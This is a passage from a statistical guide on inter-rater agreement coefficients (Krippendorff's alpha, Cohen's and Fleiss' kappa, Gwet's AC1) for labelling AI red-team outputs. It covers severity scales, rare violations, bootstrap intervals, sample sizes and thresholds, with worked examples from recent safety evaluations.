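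An undefined value is the better answer, because raters who have seen no violations have not shown that they would recognise one. The result can also change completely with one or two ratings. If one of the two raters flagged a single response out of the 200, they would agree on 99.5% of responses but alpha would be 0, and if the other rater flagged the same response, alpha would be 1. This can easily happen when a red team tests a model that produces few violations, and the team should then publish the raw counts.

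### Why alpha treats raters as interchangeable

If two raters swapped their labels on some of the responses, alpha would stay the same, because the coincidence matrix does not record who gave which label. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a requirement for a reliability measure. A test of reproducibility should not depend on who did the labelling. They add that, contrary to a common belief, having more raters does not in itself lower alpha.

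Because alpha treats raters as interchangeable, it also counts a difference in strictness as disagreement. Suppose one rater flags 10 of 100 responses, and a second flags the same 10 and 20 more. Alpha is 0.38, while Cohen's kappa, which uses each rater's own flagging rate to estimate chance agreement, is 0.41. Alpha's treatment makes sense for a violation rate, because the first rater alone would have reported 10% and the second 30%.

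However, alpha does not identify the source of disagreement. The same value can come from a panel that is uncertain throughout or from one rater who misread the policy while the others agreed. A team can distinguish these cases by recalculating alpha without each rater in turn and comparing the raters' flagging rates.

### Severity scales

So far every mismatch has counted equally, which is the nominal form of alpha. For severity scales, alpha has a difference function, δ², which gives a weight to each pair of values c and k, so that wider mismatches can count for more. The weights enter both the observed and the expected disagreement:

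α = 1 − (n − 1) × Σ o_ck δ²_ck / Σ n_c n_k δ²_ck

Each sum includes every pair of different values once. In the nominal form, all the weights are 1. In the interval form, the weight is the squared difference between the two scores, so a 1 and a 4 get a weight of 9.

The ordinal form doesn't assume that the steps on the scale are equal. It measures the distance between two scores by counting the labels between them, plus half of the labels at each of the two scores. Krippendorff's example contains 9 ones, 13 twos and 10 threes, so the distance from 1 to 3 is 4.5 + 13 + 5 = 22.5, which is then squared. A score that nobody used adds nothing to the distance.

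For the same 40 labels, the three forms give:

| Form | Weight of 1 against 2 | Weight of 1 against 4 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1 | 1 | 0.743 |
| Ordinal | 11² = 121 | 30² = 900 | 0.815 |
| Interval | 1 | 9 | 0.849 |

The weights are comparable only within a row, because multiplying them all by the same number leaves alpha unchanged. Alpha rises down the table because most mismatches are small. Three quarters are between neighbouring values, compared with about half expected by chance. The effect is larger in Hayes and Krippendorff's example, in which five observers judged how competitive 40 newspaper articles made a political candidate sound. About 95% of their mismatches were between neighbouring scores, and alpha was 0.48 in the nominal form and 0.76 in the ordinal form. If most mismatches were between opposite ends of the scale, the ordinal form would give a lower value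 than the nominal form.

#### When a severity scale counts as ordered

Scores are ordered if each step up means more of the same thing. A scale from "not at all harmful" to "extremely harmful" meets this condition, but adding refusals to it can break the order. Van Doren and Ford put default refusals at level 0, below "not at all harmful", and Ford and colleagues also separated refusals from harmless answers. Separating them helps to show where raters disagree. But an ordinal alpha calculated on all six levels would treat a refusal as less harmful than a harmless answer, which it is not. It is safer to record refusals in a separate column and calculate alpha on the five harm levels.

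The interval form needs the stronger assumption that the steps are equal. Few teams could show that the step from "mildly" to "moderately" harmful is as large as the step from "very" to "extremely" harmful. Hughes shows that, in a simple model where the steps are equal and each score is the response's own level plus random error, alpha is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses.

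For most harm scales the ordinal form is the natural choice, but it gives oddly large weight to small disagreements when nearly all the labels are at the bottom of the scale. Suppose 100 labels consist of 81 ones, 10 twos, 4 threes, 3 fours and 2 fives. The ordinal distance is 45.5 from 1 to 2 and only 58.5 from 1 to 5. After squaring, a disagreement between "not at all" and "mildly" harmful counts 60% as much as one between the two ends of the scale. In the interval form it would count about 6% as much.

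Red-teamers' disagreements are often between adjacent levels. Ford and colleagues found that disagreements were most common between levels 1 and 2 and that extreme mismatches were virtually absent, so the choice of ordinal weights could change their coefficients considerably. Gwet objects to ordinal weights that depend on the sample, because they are hard to interpret and may make alpha less stable. He proposes fixed weights, which on a five-point scale would count a one-step disagreement a tenth as much as a disagreement between the two ends.

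Readers therefore can't tell from the word "ordinal" alone which distance function a paper used. For ordinal data, Hughes lists the squared difference between ranks. This is Krippendorff's interval formula, and it would give 0.849 in the example above instead of 0.815. A team should choose its distance function before seeing which one gives the highest alpha, and name the one it used.

The cutoff used to convert scores into yes/no labels also affects alpha. If the values in Krippendorff's example were severity scores and a team counted 3 or more as a violation, alpha for the labels would be 0.77. It would be 0.72 with a cutoff of 2 and 0.85 with a cutoff of 4.

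### Several labels on one response

Some exercises let raters attach several labels to a response, for example both "stereotype" and "dangerous advice", which makes the data multi-valued. The nominal form of alpha would treat any two different sets of labels as a complete mismatch. For example, "stereotype" alone would differ as much from "stereotype" and "dangerous advice" together as from "privacy" alone.

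For two sets C and K, Krippendorff counts the labels that appear in one set but not the other:

difference = |C| + |K| − 2|C ∩ K|

Here |C| is the number of labels in C, and |C ∩ K| is the number that the two sets share. For "stereotype" against "stereotype, dangerous advice", the difference is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. The largest possible difference is |C| + |K|, here 3, which would occur if the sets shared no labels. The observed disagreement is the sum of the differences across all pairs of sets, divided by the sum of their largest possible differences. The expected disagreement is the same ratio for the pairs that chance would produce. In this version, each set contains at least one label, so a red team would need a label for "no violation".

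There are other ways to measure the distance between sets. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) lists three that researchers use inside alpha:

- **Hamming distance** is the share of all available labels on which the two sets differ. With five labels available, the pair above differs on one of them, so the distance is 0.20.
- **Jaccard distance** is the share of the labels used by either rater that the other did not use. For the same pair it is 0.50.
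- **MASI distance** starts from the overlap that Jaccard measures and reduces the credit for it when the sets are not identical. For the same pair it is about 0.67.

The same two answers can therefore count as a fifth of a complete disagreement or as two thirds of one. According to *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022), the value of alpha that counts as acceptable varies greatly with the distance function. When a team reports an average MASI score without alpha, the result also lacks a correction for chance.

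The multi-valued form is best suited to judging a whole scheme of harm categories, but separate yes/no columns are usually more useful for a violation rate.

### Pseudocode and software

The following procedure works without a coincidence matrix. The `distance` function returns δ², which is 0 if two yes/no labels match and 1 if they differ.

```
alpha(units, distance):
    drop every unit with fewer than two labels
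    n = number of labels left
    count[v] = number of times value v occurs among them

    Do = 0
    for each unit:
        m = number of labels on the unit
        for each pair of labels (a, b) on the unit:
            Do = Do + 2 * distance(a, b) / (m - 1)
    Do = Do / n

    De = 0
    for each pair of different values (c, k):
        De = De + 2 * count[c] * count[k] * distance(c, k)
    De = De / (n * (n - 1))

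    if De = 0: return "undefined"
    return 1 - Do / De
```

Each pair appears once in the loops, and the factor of 2 accounts for the two orders.

Most teams will prefer to use an existing package. The `krippendorff` package, which Castro introduced in *Fast Krippendorff* (2017), reached version 0.8.2 in November 2025 and supports Python 3.10 to 3.14. It builds a table with a row and a column for every possible value, so it suits yes/no labels and short scales better than data with hundreds of values. NLTK's function accepts sets of labels and distance measures such as MASI, but it returns 1 when all the labels are the same, which users need to watch for.

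Several R packages calculate alpha. The `irr` package does so with its `kripp.alpha` function, and Gamer, Lemon and colleagues released a new version, 0.85, as *irr* (2026) in June. Hughes's package is at version 2.0-3. According to *Measuring Agreement Using Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient*, it offers both the customary method and one of his own, which he prefers for small datasets. A team that uses his method should say so. For multi-valued data, Drake's *Package {mvalpha}* (2026) implements the method from Krippendorff and Craggs's *The Reliability of Multi-Valued Coding of Data* (2016). The package distinguishes a missing answer (`NA`) from an answer with no labels (`NULL`). Gwet's *irrCAC* (2019) calculates alpha and other coefficients, but its current version dates from September 2019.

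Users of the statistics programs SPSS and SAS can download the KALPHA macro from Hayes's page *My Macros and Code for SPSS, SAS, and R*. The macro handles missing labels and prints the coincidence matrix on request.

KALPHA and Hughes's package take one row per response, while Castro's takes one row per rater. A table entered the wrong way round can produce a plausible number without an error message. Krippendorff's example with four observers is a good test to run before a team analyzes its own data. The nominal form should give 0.743 and the interval form 0.849, and an ordinal result of 0.815 confirms that the package uses Krippendorff's own ordinal weights.

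## Choosing a coefficient when most responses are safe

Software will usually print several agreement coefficients for the same labels, and on red-team data they can support opposite conclusions. Suppose two raters label 200 responses:

| | Rater B: unsafe | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: unsafe** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Rater A: safe** | 6 | 184 | 190 |
| **Total** | 10 | 190 | 200 |

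The raters agree on 188 responses, or 94%. Alpha is 0.37, which looks poor, while another coefficient, AC1, is 0.93, which looks nearly perfect. Both use the formula (Ao − Ae)/(1 − Ae) with the same observed agreement, Ao = 0.94, so they differ only because they use different values for Ae, the agreement expected by chance.

### What each coefficient counts as chance

Chance agreement in Scott's pi is calculated as if every rater labeled at random, using each label in the same proportion as all the raters combined. In the table, 20 of the 400 labels are "unsafe", or 5%. Two raters who each flagged 5% of responses at random would agree on 90.5% of them, so Ae is 0.905 and pi is 0.035/0.095, or 0.37.

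Cohen's kappa also estimates chance agreement by assuming random labelling, but it uses each rater's own flagging rate. Both raters flagged ten responses here, so kappa equals Scott's pi.

Fleiss' kappa extends pi, rather than Cohen's kappa, to three or more raters. Artstein and Poesio blame Fleiss's choice of name in 1971 for a lot of later confusion, and a "kappa" reported for five raters is often this coefficient. Fleiss' kappa averages the share of agreeing pairs of labels across responses, then uses the pooled rates to correct that average for chance agreement. With two raters, it is the same as pi.

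Here alpha is 0.370 and pi is 0.368. They differ only by alpha's small-sample term, which *Do Not Force Agreement* (Feng and Zhao, 2016) gives as (1 − π)/(2n), where π is the value of Scott's pi and n is the number of responses. Feng and Zhao object that alpha therefore falls as a sample grows, even if all the proportions stay the same. With 200 responses, the effect is negligible.

AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in 2008, rests on a different idea of chance. Raters guess on only some of the responses, and when they guess, they are as likely to say "unsafe" as "safe". Two guessers therefore agree half the time. To estimate how much guessing goes on, Gwet looks at how evenly the labels are split. If p₁ is the pooled share of "unsafe" labels, the estimate is p₁(1 − p₁) divided by its largest possible value, 1/4:

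Ae = ½ × p₁(1 − p₁)/¼ = 2p₁(1 − p₁)

With p₁ = 0.05, the estimated share of guessing is 19% and Ae is 0.095. AC1 is then (0.94 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095), or 0.93. (AC2 is the version for ordered scales.)

The agreement expected by chance (Ae) is about 0.9 for pi, kappa and alpha, but less than 0.1 for AC1. If half the labels were "unsafe", Ae would be 0.5 for all four, and the coefficients would be equal.

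### Raters who flag at different rates

Pi and kappa separate when one rater is stricter than the other. Suppose two pairs of raters each label 100 responses, and each pair agrees on 60 of them, 30 unsafe and 30 safe. In the first pair, the 40 disputes are split evenly. In the second, they all go the same way:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged by each rater | 50 and 50 | 70 and 30 |
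| Observed agreement | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Expected agreement, pi | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected agreement, kappa | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| **Scott's pi** | **0.20** | **0.20** |
| **Cohen's kappa** | **0.20** | **0.31** |

The second pair gets the higher kappa, even though one rater would have published a violation rate of 70% and the other 30%. Hayes and Krippendorff object that kappa is lower when raters agree on how common each category is, and that systematic disagreement can inflate it. Krippendorff had argued against kappa at greater length in *Reliability in Content Analysis* (2004).

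Artstein and Poesio think "punishes" is too strong, because observed and expected agreement come from the same labels and raters cannot change one while holding the other fixed. They also think kappa can help in judging how far to trust the labels on which two particular raters agree. If an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst both say "buy", the advice deserves more confidence than the same advice from two optimists. Likewise, a flag from both a lenient and a strict red-teamer is better evidence of a violation than a flag from two strict ones. To judge whether another panel would produce the same labels, however, Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or alpha.

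The objection matters less when violations are rare. If all 12 disputes in the 200-response table went the same way, one rater would report a rate of 8% and the other 2%, but kappa would rise only from 0.37 to 0.38. The gap between coefficients also shrinks with more raters. In an annotation study with 18 people, Artstein and Poesio found no difference beyond the third decimal place.

### The prevalence dispute

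The larger quarrel is about what happens to all these coefficients when one label dominates. Here is the original table between two others with the same 94% agreement:

| Both unsafe | Disputed | Both safe | Pi, kappa and alpha | AC1 | Agreement on "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 12 | 94 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 94% |
| 4 | 12 | 184 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 40% |
| 0 | 12 | 188 | −0.03 | 0.94 | 0% |

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described this pattern, in which raters agree on nearly everything but kappa is still low, as a paradox. Gwet (2013), in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*, makes the same criticism of pi and alpha and argues that a coefficient of agreement has to be high if raters strongly agree. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) describes alpha as the dominant coefficient in communication research and kappa as the dominant one in other fields,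 but finds that complaints about such paradoxes have grown since 2013.

Krippendorff answers with an example about a rare disease, in a passage that Gwet quotes. Two doctors give the same test to 1,000 people. Each finds one case, but in different people, so the doctors agree on 998 results and never on who is ill. Kappa and alpha are both just below zero. Krippendorff considers that correct, because nobody should trust a doctor who treats patients based on such a test. When almost everything gets the same label, the data contain little evidence that the raters can tell one item from another.

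Gwet replies that whether a test can detect a rare trait is a separate question and needs a different study design. He then reverses the example. If nearly everyone has the disease and each doctor finds one healthy person, again not the same one, the coefficients are just as low, even though the doctors have correctly identified 998 patients. But Gwet assumes that those 998 diagnoses are correct. The labels show only that both doctors say "ill" almost every time and never agree on an exception. Two doctors who never looked at the results could produce the same labels.

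#### What specific agreement shows

The table can settle part of this if agreement is calculated for each label separately. Specific agreement on "unsafe" is the share of "unsafe" labels that the other rater matched:

specific agreement = 2 × both unsafe / (2 × both unsafe + disputed) = 8/20 = 40%

Specific agreement for "safe" is 368/380, or 97%. With more than two raters, specific agreement is the category's diagonal cell in the coincidence matrix divided by its row total.

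So when one rater flags a response, the other flags it only 40% of the time. A reader who saw only the 94% agreement, or an AC1 of 0.93, would not expect this. Alpha and kappa are much closer to the 40% figure. Artstein and Poesio show that when two raters flag at the same rate and violations are rare, kappa is approximately the specific agreement on the rare label. Here kappa is 0.37, just 0.03 below the specific agreement of 0.40. Artstein and Poesio consider such low values justified, since raters who can barely distinguish violations from safe responses can still agree on the common label.

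Matching on 40% of "unsafe" labels is still far better than guessing. Two raters who each flagged 5% of responses at random would match on about 5% of their "unsafe" labels. The agreement in the table is (0.40 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05) = 0.37 of the way from that chance level to perfect agreement, the same value as before.

AC1 fails this test badly. In the last row of the table, the raters never flag the same response, yet AC1 is slightly higher than in the row above. Two raters who each flag 5% of responses at random get an AC1 of 0.90. Gwet could reply that these raters are not guessing in his sense, because a guesser would flag half the responses. But on a red-team panel, a tired rater who has passed the last hundred responses is likely to guess "safe".

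Feng and Zhao defend AC1 by arguing that chance agreement should be higher on hard tasks, where people guess more. They report a strong positive correlation between difficulty and AC1's chance term, and a strong negative one for alpha's, which they say measures skewness instead of chance. Their argument has some merit as a description of raters' behaviour, since people who pass an obviously harmless recipe are not guessing. But AC1 estimates difficulty from how the labels split. A red team's labels are lopsided because developers have trained the model to refuse, and the few remaining violations may be the hardest responses to judge.

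Simulations also favour the critics. Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, recommend AC2 and the Brennan–Prediger coefficient because they change less when the categories are used unevenly. Brennan–Prediger treats all labels as equally likely by chance, so Ae is always 0.5 for a yes/no label, and all three rows of the table get 0.88. This stability is unhelpful for a violation rate, because the value is the same whether the raters agree on 94% of "unsafe" labels or on none.

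When violations are rare, a low alpha is weak evidence of careless raters. According to Artstein and Poesio's summary, Krippendorff advises that each category be common enough in the sample to produce at least five agreements by chance. With violations at 5%, the 200 responses in the table would produce only 200 × 0.05² = 0.5 chance agreements on violations. A team would need 2,000 doubly labelled responses to reach five.

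### What recent safety studies report

*RedVox* tests how speech models respond to harmful and stereotyping requests in five languages. In *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) checked their automated judge by having two annotators independently label 250 responses, in subsets of 50. The paper reports agreement as AC1 because the labels were skewed. AC1 was 0.95 for whether the response was related to the request, and 0.65 for whether it was safe, controversial or unsafe. Merging "controversial" and "unsafe" raised the safety figure to 0.78.

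The AC1 of 0.95 is the least informative of these. The annotators labelled only 3.6% of responses as unrelated, and if each had applied that label to 3.6% of responses at random, AC1 would still have been about 0.93. At that rate, an AC1 of 0.95 corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.3.

The AC1 of 0.78 is better evidence. In the full benchmark, the automated judge put roughly a fifth of responses in the merged category. If the annotators did the same, random labelling at those rates would have given an AC1 of about 0.53. The observed 0.78 corresponds to a kappa that is also about 0.53. These conversions are rough, but they show why an AC1 should be reported with the share of each label.

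Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, report alpha, kappa and raw agreement together. Their raters are six AI models, not people, but the statistics behave in the same way. Each model answered six yes/no questions about a chatbot's responses, and part of the study tested whether a model's verdicts stayed the same after the text was translated from English into five other languages. On 300 responses to requests such as those for financial advice, two of the judges gave these results for "Is the response safe?":

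| Judge | Raw agreement across languages | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Command-A | 98.67% | 0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.04% | 0.58 |

Haiku had the lowest raw agreement and the highest alpha of the five judges whose alpha could be calculated. The figures imply that Haiku used its less common verdict in about 39% of cases and Command-A in under 1%. Command-A was consistent mainly because it nearly always gave the same answer. The sixth judge, GPT-4o-mini, always gave the same answer, so its agreement was 100% and its alpha was undefined.

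A more extreme case shows why the raw figures are worth printing. On whether the response was a refusal, Command-A had 99.89% agreement and an alpha of 0.00. One stray verdict among the 1,800 would produce these numbers. One verdict is not enough to call Command-A unreliable, and we can't call it reliable at identifying refusals either, because it was shown almost none.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues include raw agreement because skewed labels can deflate alpha and kappa, but they accept a judge as consistent only if raw agreement and alpha are both high.

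### Rarer harm or harder cases

When alpha drops from one model to the next, the second model's violations may be rarer, or its responses may be harder to judge. Alpha cannot distinguish these explanations, because different combinations of raters and true violation rates can produce the same table of ratings.

Suppose the raters' errors are unrelated once the true status of a response is fixed, an assumption called conditional independence. Either of these pairs would then be expected to produce the original table, with 4 responses flagged by both, 12 disputed and 184 passed by both:

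| | Rarer harm | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 2% | 5% |
| Sensitivity of each rater | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Specificity of each rater | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Alpha on the 200 responses | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Alpha if half the responses were violations | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The first pair are excellent raters, and should produce the balanced table with 94 shared flags if violations were common. This is the critics' strongest case, since only the material has changed, not the raters. Even so, the low alpha is a fair warning about the labels, because good raters can produce poor data when violations are rare enough. Each rater flags ten responses, but only about four are violations, since a 3% error rate on 196 harmless responses produces about six false alarms.

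The bottom row of the table suggests a test in which the same raters blindly label a second, shuffled set of responses, about half of them violations. If alpha rises to around 0.9, rarity was the main cause of the low alpha. If it stays near 0.4, the raters are missing violations or reading the policy differently. The added violations have to be as subtle as those the model produces, because blatant ones would give any panel a high alpha. The result describes the raters, so it should not replace the alpha for the responses behind the published rate.

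Published figures for several models, such as those from Van Doren and Ford, allow a cruder version of the same test. The last column below shows the alpha each model would have had if raters had disagreed about it as often as they did about GPT-4o, so that only the harm rate differed. This is only a rough guide because it treats severity ratings as yes/no labels.

| Model | Harm rate | Reported alpha | Alpha if only the harm rate differed |
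|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 11% | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | 0.69 | 0.88 |

The rarity of harmful responses explains part of the low alpha for Claude, but probably not most of it. It explains none of the shortfall for Pixtral, whose harmful responses were common. Van Doren and Ford found notable disagreement at the top of the scale about how severe Pixtral's harmful responses were. That disagreement would affect a rate that counts only severe harm much more than one that counts any harm.

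They attribute the low agreement on Claude's responses to its many refusals, because more than half of the disagreements were about whether a response was a refusal or a harmless answer. This may be right, but it depends on how they calculated alpha. The annotators gave both kinds of response a 1 and marked refusals with a separate flag. If they calculated alpha from the five harm scores, a refusal and a harmless answer counted as a match, so disputes between them could not have lowered it. If refusals had their own level, those disputes did lower alpha, although they don't affect the harm rate. Recalculating alpha on the yes/no verdict used for the harm rate would resolve this uncertainty.

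### Which coefficient to report

A violation rate should be reported with alpha, calculated separately for each model from the same yes/no verdicts as the rate. Fleiss' kappa is an adequate substitute if every response has the same number of labels. Cohen's kappa will seldom differ much from alpha when violations are rare, but it measures agreement between two particular people, and the team would do better to publish each person's flagging rate.

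A team can report AC1 alongside alpha, for example to allow comparison with *RedVox*, if the share of "unsafe" labels appears next to it. AC1 should not be the only coefficient, and a team should not switch to it after seeing a low alpha.

Whichever coefficient a team chooses, it should also publish the counts and the specific agreement on "unsafe", so that readers can calculate the other coefficients themselves. For the 200 responses here, the team could write: "Alpha was 0.37. Both raters flagged 4 responses, only one rater flagged 12 (6 each), and neither flagged 184. Agreement was 94% overall and 40% on 'unsafe'."

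## How certain the coefficient is and what value is enough

The alpha of 0.37 for the 200 responses in the last section depends on very few labels. If both raters had flagged two of the responses they disputed, there would be 6 joint flags, 10 disputes and 184 joint passes, and alpha would be 0.52. If they had instead disputed two of the four responses they both flagged, alpha would be 0.19. Raw agreement would change only from 94% to 95% in the first case and to 93% in the second. Nearly all the information about alpha comes from the 16 responses that at least one rater flagged, so alpha is much less certain than a sample of 200 suggests.

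### Bootstrap intervals

A team that labels only a sample twice wants to know what alpha would be if the raters had labelled everything. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a bootstrap interval, which comes from drawing new samples out of the old one and seeing how much alpha varies. For the 200 responses, the procedure is:

1. Draw 200 responses at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep all the labels on a response together.
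2. Calculate alpha for the new set, including its expected disagreement.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times. Hayes and Krippendorff say that further repetitions add little precision.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

The interval for the original table runs from about 0.06 to 0.65. The share of results below a chosen minimum also estimates the risk that the true alpha is below that minimum.

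The bootstrap can only reuse what is in the sample. If a sample of 200 responses contains a single flag, about 37% of the resamples will contain no flag, and alpha will be undefined for them. *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units* (Krippendorff, 2006) excludes samples with perfect agreement and samples in which all labels but one are identical. If a sample has 12 disputes and no joint flags, no resample can contain a joint flag either. The interval will then lie entirely at or below zero, even if the raters would have agreed on a few violations in a larger sample.

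Hayes and Krippendorff illustrate the method with five observers' ratings of the tone of the 40 newspaper articles. Ordinal alpha was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They estimate a 95% chance that the true value is below 0.80 and about a 1% chance that it is below 0.70. They conclude that the data would very likely be too unreliable for research that requires an alpha of 0.80, but that accepting them for research that requires 0.70 would carry little risk.

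### Resampling pairs, responses or conversations

That conclusion is too strong, because Hayes and Krippendorff resampled pairs of judgments instead of whole articles. Most articles had four judgments, which make six pairs. If one observer misreads an article, three of its six pairs can disagree for the same reason, but the procedure treats all 239 pairs as independent.

The published scores allow a rough check. The interval form of alpha is 0.757, almost the same as the ordinal form. A large-sample approximation that treats each article as one unit gives it a 95% interval of about 0.66 to 0.85, which is nearly twice as wide. Under this approximation, alpha has about an 80% chance of falling below 0.80 and more than a 10% chance of falling below 0.70.

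In simulations with 100 units, *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) found that the 95% intervals from Krippendorff's procedure typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. Intervals made by resampling whole units contained it close to 95% of the time. Hughes reports a figure of 74% for Krippendorff's procedure in his own simulations. The categories Zapf and colleagues simulated all had probabilities of at least 10%, so resampling whole units may not work as well when violations make up 5% or 1% of responses.

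Krippendorff's procedure also keeps the expected disagreement fixed at its value in the original sample, on the grounds that it is generally more stable than the observed disagreement. Hughes at first did the same while resampling whole units. His later paper, *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022), shows that keeping it fixed makes intervals far too narrow when there are few units and agreement is high. Recalculating the expected disagreement helped but did not fully fix this in sets of 4 to 16 units. A jackknife, which recalculates the coefficient with each unit left out in turn, came close to 95% coverage. On Krippendorff's example with twelve units, the older interval was 0.46 to 1.00 and the jackknife interval was 0.23 to 0.95.

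With two raters, each response has only one pair of labels, so resampling pairs is the same as resampling responses. The choice matters when three or more people label each response. Fixing the expected disagreement matters less for rare yes/no labels. For the 200 responses, fixing it gives an interval of roughly 0 to 0.7, slightly wider than before.

Teams often need to resample red-team data in even larger units, such as whole chats. Suppose the 200 responses came from 20 chats of ten turns each, and one chat supplied all four joint flags. If a team resamples chats, about 36% of the new sets will omit that chat and have an alpha of zero or less. If it resamples single responses, fewer than 2% of the sets will contain no joint flag. Resampling chats better reflects the uncertainty in alpha, because all the evidence that the raters can agree on a violation comes from one chat.

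The same reasoning applies to responses that share a prompt. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,249 scenarios built from 157 recorded agent sessions. It computed intervals for differences in the rate of unsafe actions by resampling the original sessions, which kept all the variants of a session together. A red team should likewise resample the largest group of related responses, whether a chat or a family of prompts, and say which group it used. Resampling single responses is adequate only if each one comes from a separate chat and prompt.

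None of these methods accounts for the choice of raters. The interval shows how alpha might vary if the same people rated other responses, and a different pair of raters could produce an alpha well outside it.

### How many responses to label twice

Because alpha depends on the flagged responses, a team should plan its sample from the number of violations it expects. When violations are rare and two raters flag at about the same rate, a large-sample approximation gives the number of flags that each rater needs to produce:

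flags per rater ≈ 1.92 × α(1 − α)(2 − α) / h²

Here α is the value the team expects and h is the margin it will accept on either side. Suppose it expects an alpha of 0.80, wants a 95% interval of about ±0.10, and expects violations in 5% of responses:

1.92 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 1.20 / 0.10² ≈ 37 flags

37 / 0.05 = 740 responses

If violations make up 1% of responses, the team needs 3,700 responses. Lower agreement also requires more labelling. With an alpha of 0.50, the same margin requires 72 flags per rater, or 1,440 responses at a 5% violation rate. The team needs this many for each model whose alpha it reports separately. These numbers hold only if the responses are independent, so a team that labels several turns per chat has to multiply them by the design effect.

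ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a help page for a text-analysis program, passes on a less demanding rule from Krippendorff's textbook. With two coders and four equally common codes, showing that alpha exceeds 0.800 takes 139 codings, and showing that it exceeds 0.667 takes 81. This formula reproduces both figures:

codings = 2z² × [(1 + a)(3 − a) / (4p(1 − p)(1 − a)) − a]

In this formula, a is the minimum acceptable alpha, p is the category's share of the labels, and z is 1.65 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. For a violation rate of 5% and a minimum alpha of 0.800, it gives about 560 codings, or 280 responses with two labels each. Only about 14 of those responses would be violations.

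The rule requires few responses because its formula optimistically assumes that the true alpha lies halfway between the minimum and 1, which here means 0.90. Even if that is true, about half of all samples of this size would fail to show that alpha exceeds 0.800. If the true alpha were 0.80, the 740 responses in the first calculation would not show it either, since the interval would start near 0.70, but they would be enough to rule out 0.667.

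### Where the thresholds come from

Those two minimums come from Krippendorff, who advises treating data as reliable when alpha is at least 0.800, drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and rejecting anything lower. The numbers began as a working policy in a 1969 study of violence on television that he co-authored, and no theorem supports those particular values.

The other common scale comes from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 attached words to ranges of kappa. They called their divisions arbitrary and offered them as benchmarks for discussing an example. The two scales give different verdicts on the same value:

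| Coefficient | Landis and Koch | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.20 | Slight | Reject |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | Fair | Reject |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | Moderate | Reject |
| 0.60 to 0.667 | Substantial | Reject |
| 0.667 to 0.80 | Substantial | Tentative conclusions only |
| Above 0.80 | Almost perfect | Rely on the data |

Krippendorff's scale is a better choice than Landis and Koch's bands because it is tied to a decision. The bands give researchers a shared vocabulary, but they don't account for how the labels will be used, and "substantial" sounds like approval. The minimum alpha should depend on how serious a wrong conclusion would be, and ATLAS.ti recommends stricter criteria when a result could endanger someone's life. A minimum above 0.800 would be justified if a company is deciding whether to release a model based on how often it gives usable self-harm instructions. A team that only wants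 to know which prompts to explore next could accept a lower value.

ATLAS.ti misleadingly likens an alpha of 0.500 to tossing a coin, which would give an alpha of zero. An alpha of 0.800 means that raters disagreed a fifth as much as they would by chance.

How strict a threshold is depends on how common violations are. If each rater flags 5% of 200 responses, an alpha of 0.80 allows about four disputes. If each flags half of them, it allows about 20. Zapf and colleagues warn against simple general cutoffs for this reason. It is still useful for a team to commit to a fixed threshold before seeing its results, but the team has to work out separately how far the disagreement at a given alpha can distort the violation rate.

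The estimate of alpha for the 200 responses is 0.37, but its interval runs from 0.06 to 0.65, or from "slight" to "substantial" agreement, so calling the agreement "fair" would overstate how precisely it is known. Before claiming that alpha meets a minimum, a team should check that the lower end of the interval is above that minimum.

Some researchers instead test whether agreement is significantly better than chance. Alpha for the 200 responses passes this test because its interval excludes zero, yet specific agreement on "unsafe" is only 40%. With enough data, almost any panel passes. If two raters labelled 2,000 responses and each flagged 5%, even an alpha of 0.10 would be clearly distinguishable from zero. Passing shows only that the labels have some connection with the responses. Hayes and Krippendorff call the hypothesis of chance agreement irrelevant to reliability, because researchers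 need to know whether the remaining disagreement is small enough for their intended use of the data.

### Values in recent safety labelling

In *AURA-Eval*, each scenario stops at a risky decision and asks the agent for its next thought and action. AI models judge the results, and three people independently labelled 243 of them as a check. The labels covered whether the agent's reasoning recognised the risk, what type of action it took and whether the action was safe:

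| Label | Samples | Pairwise agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk detection | 82 | 64% | 0.51 |
| Action type | 77 | 78% | 0.73 |
| Action safety | 84 | 89% | 0.76 |
| All together | 243 | 77% | 0.74 |

Shang and colleagues note that the overall alpha exceeds 0.667, but they still base their main claims on action type and action safety. They use risk detection only as a diagnostic, which is the right way to treat a measure with a low alpha.

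The overall alpha of 0.74 deserves less weight than the values for the three separate labels, which average about 0.67 when weighted by sample size. The overall figure is higher because it pools three sets of categories that nobody could confuse with one another, which raises the disagreement expected by chance. The reported figures imply a chance agreement of 11% for the pooled labels, compared with 20% to 54% for the three labels separately.

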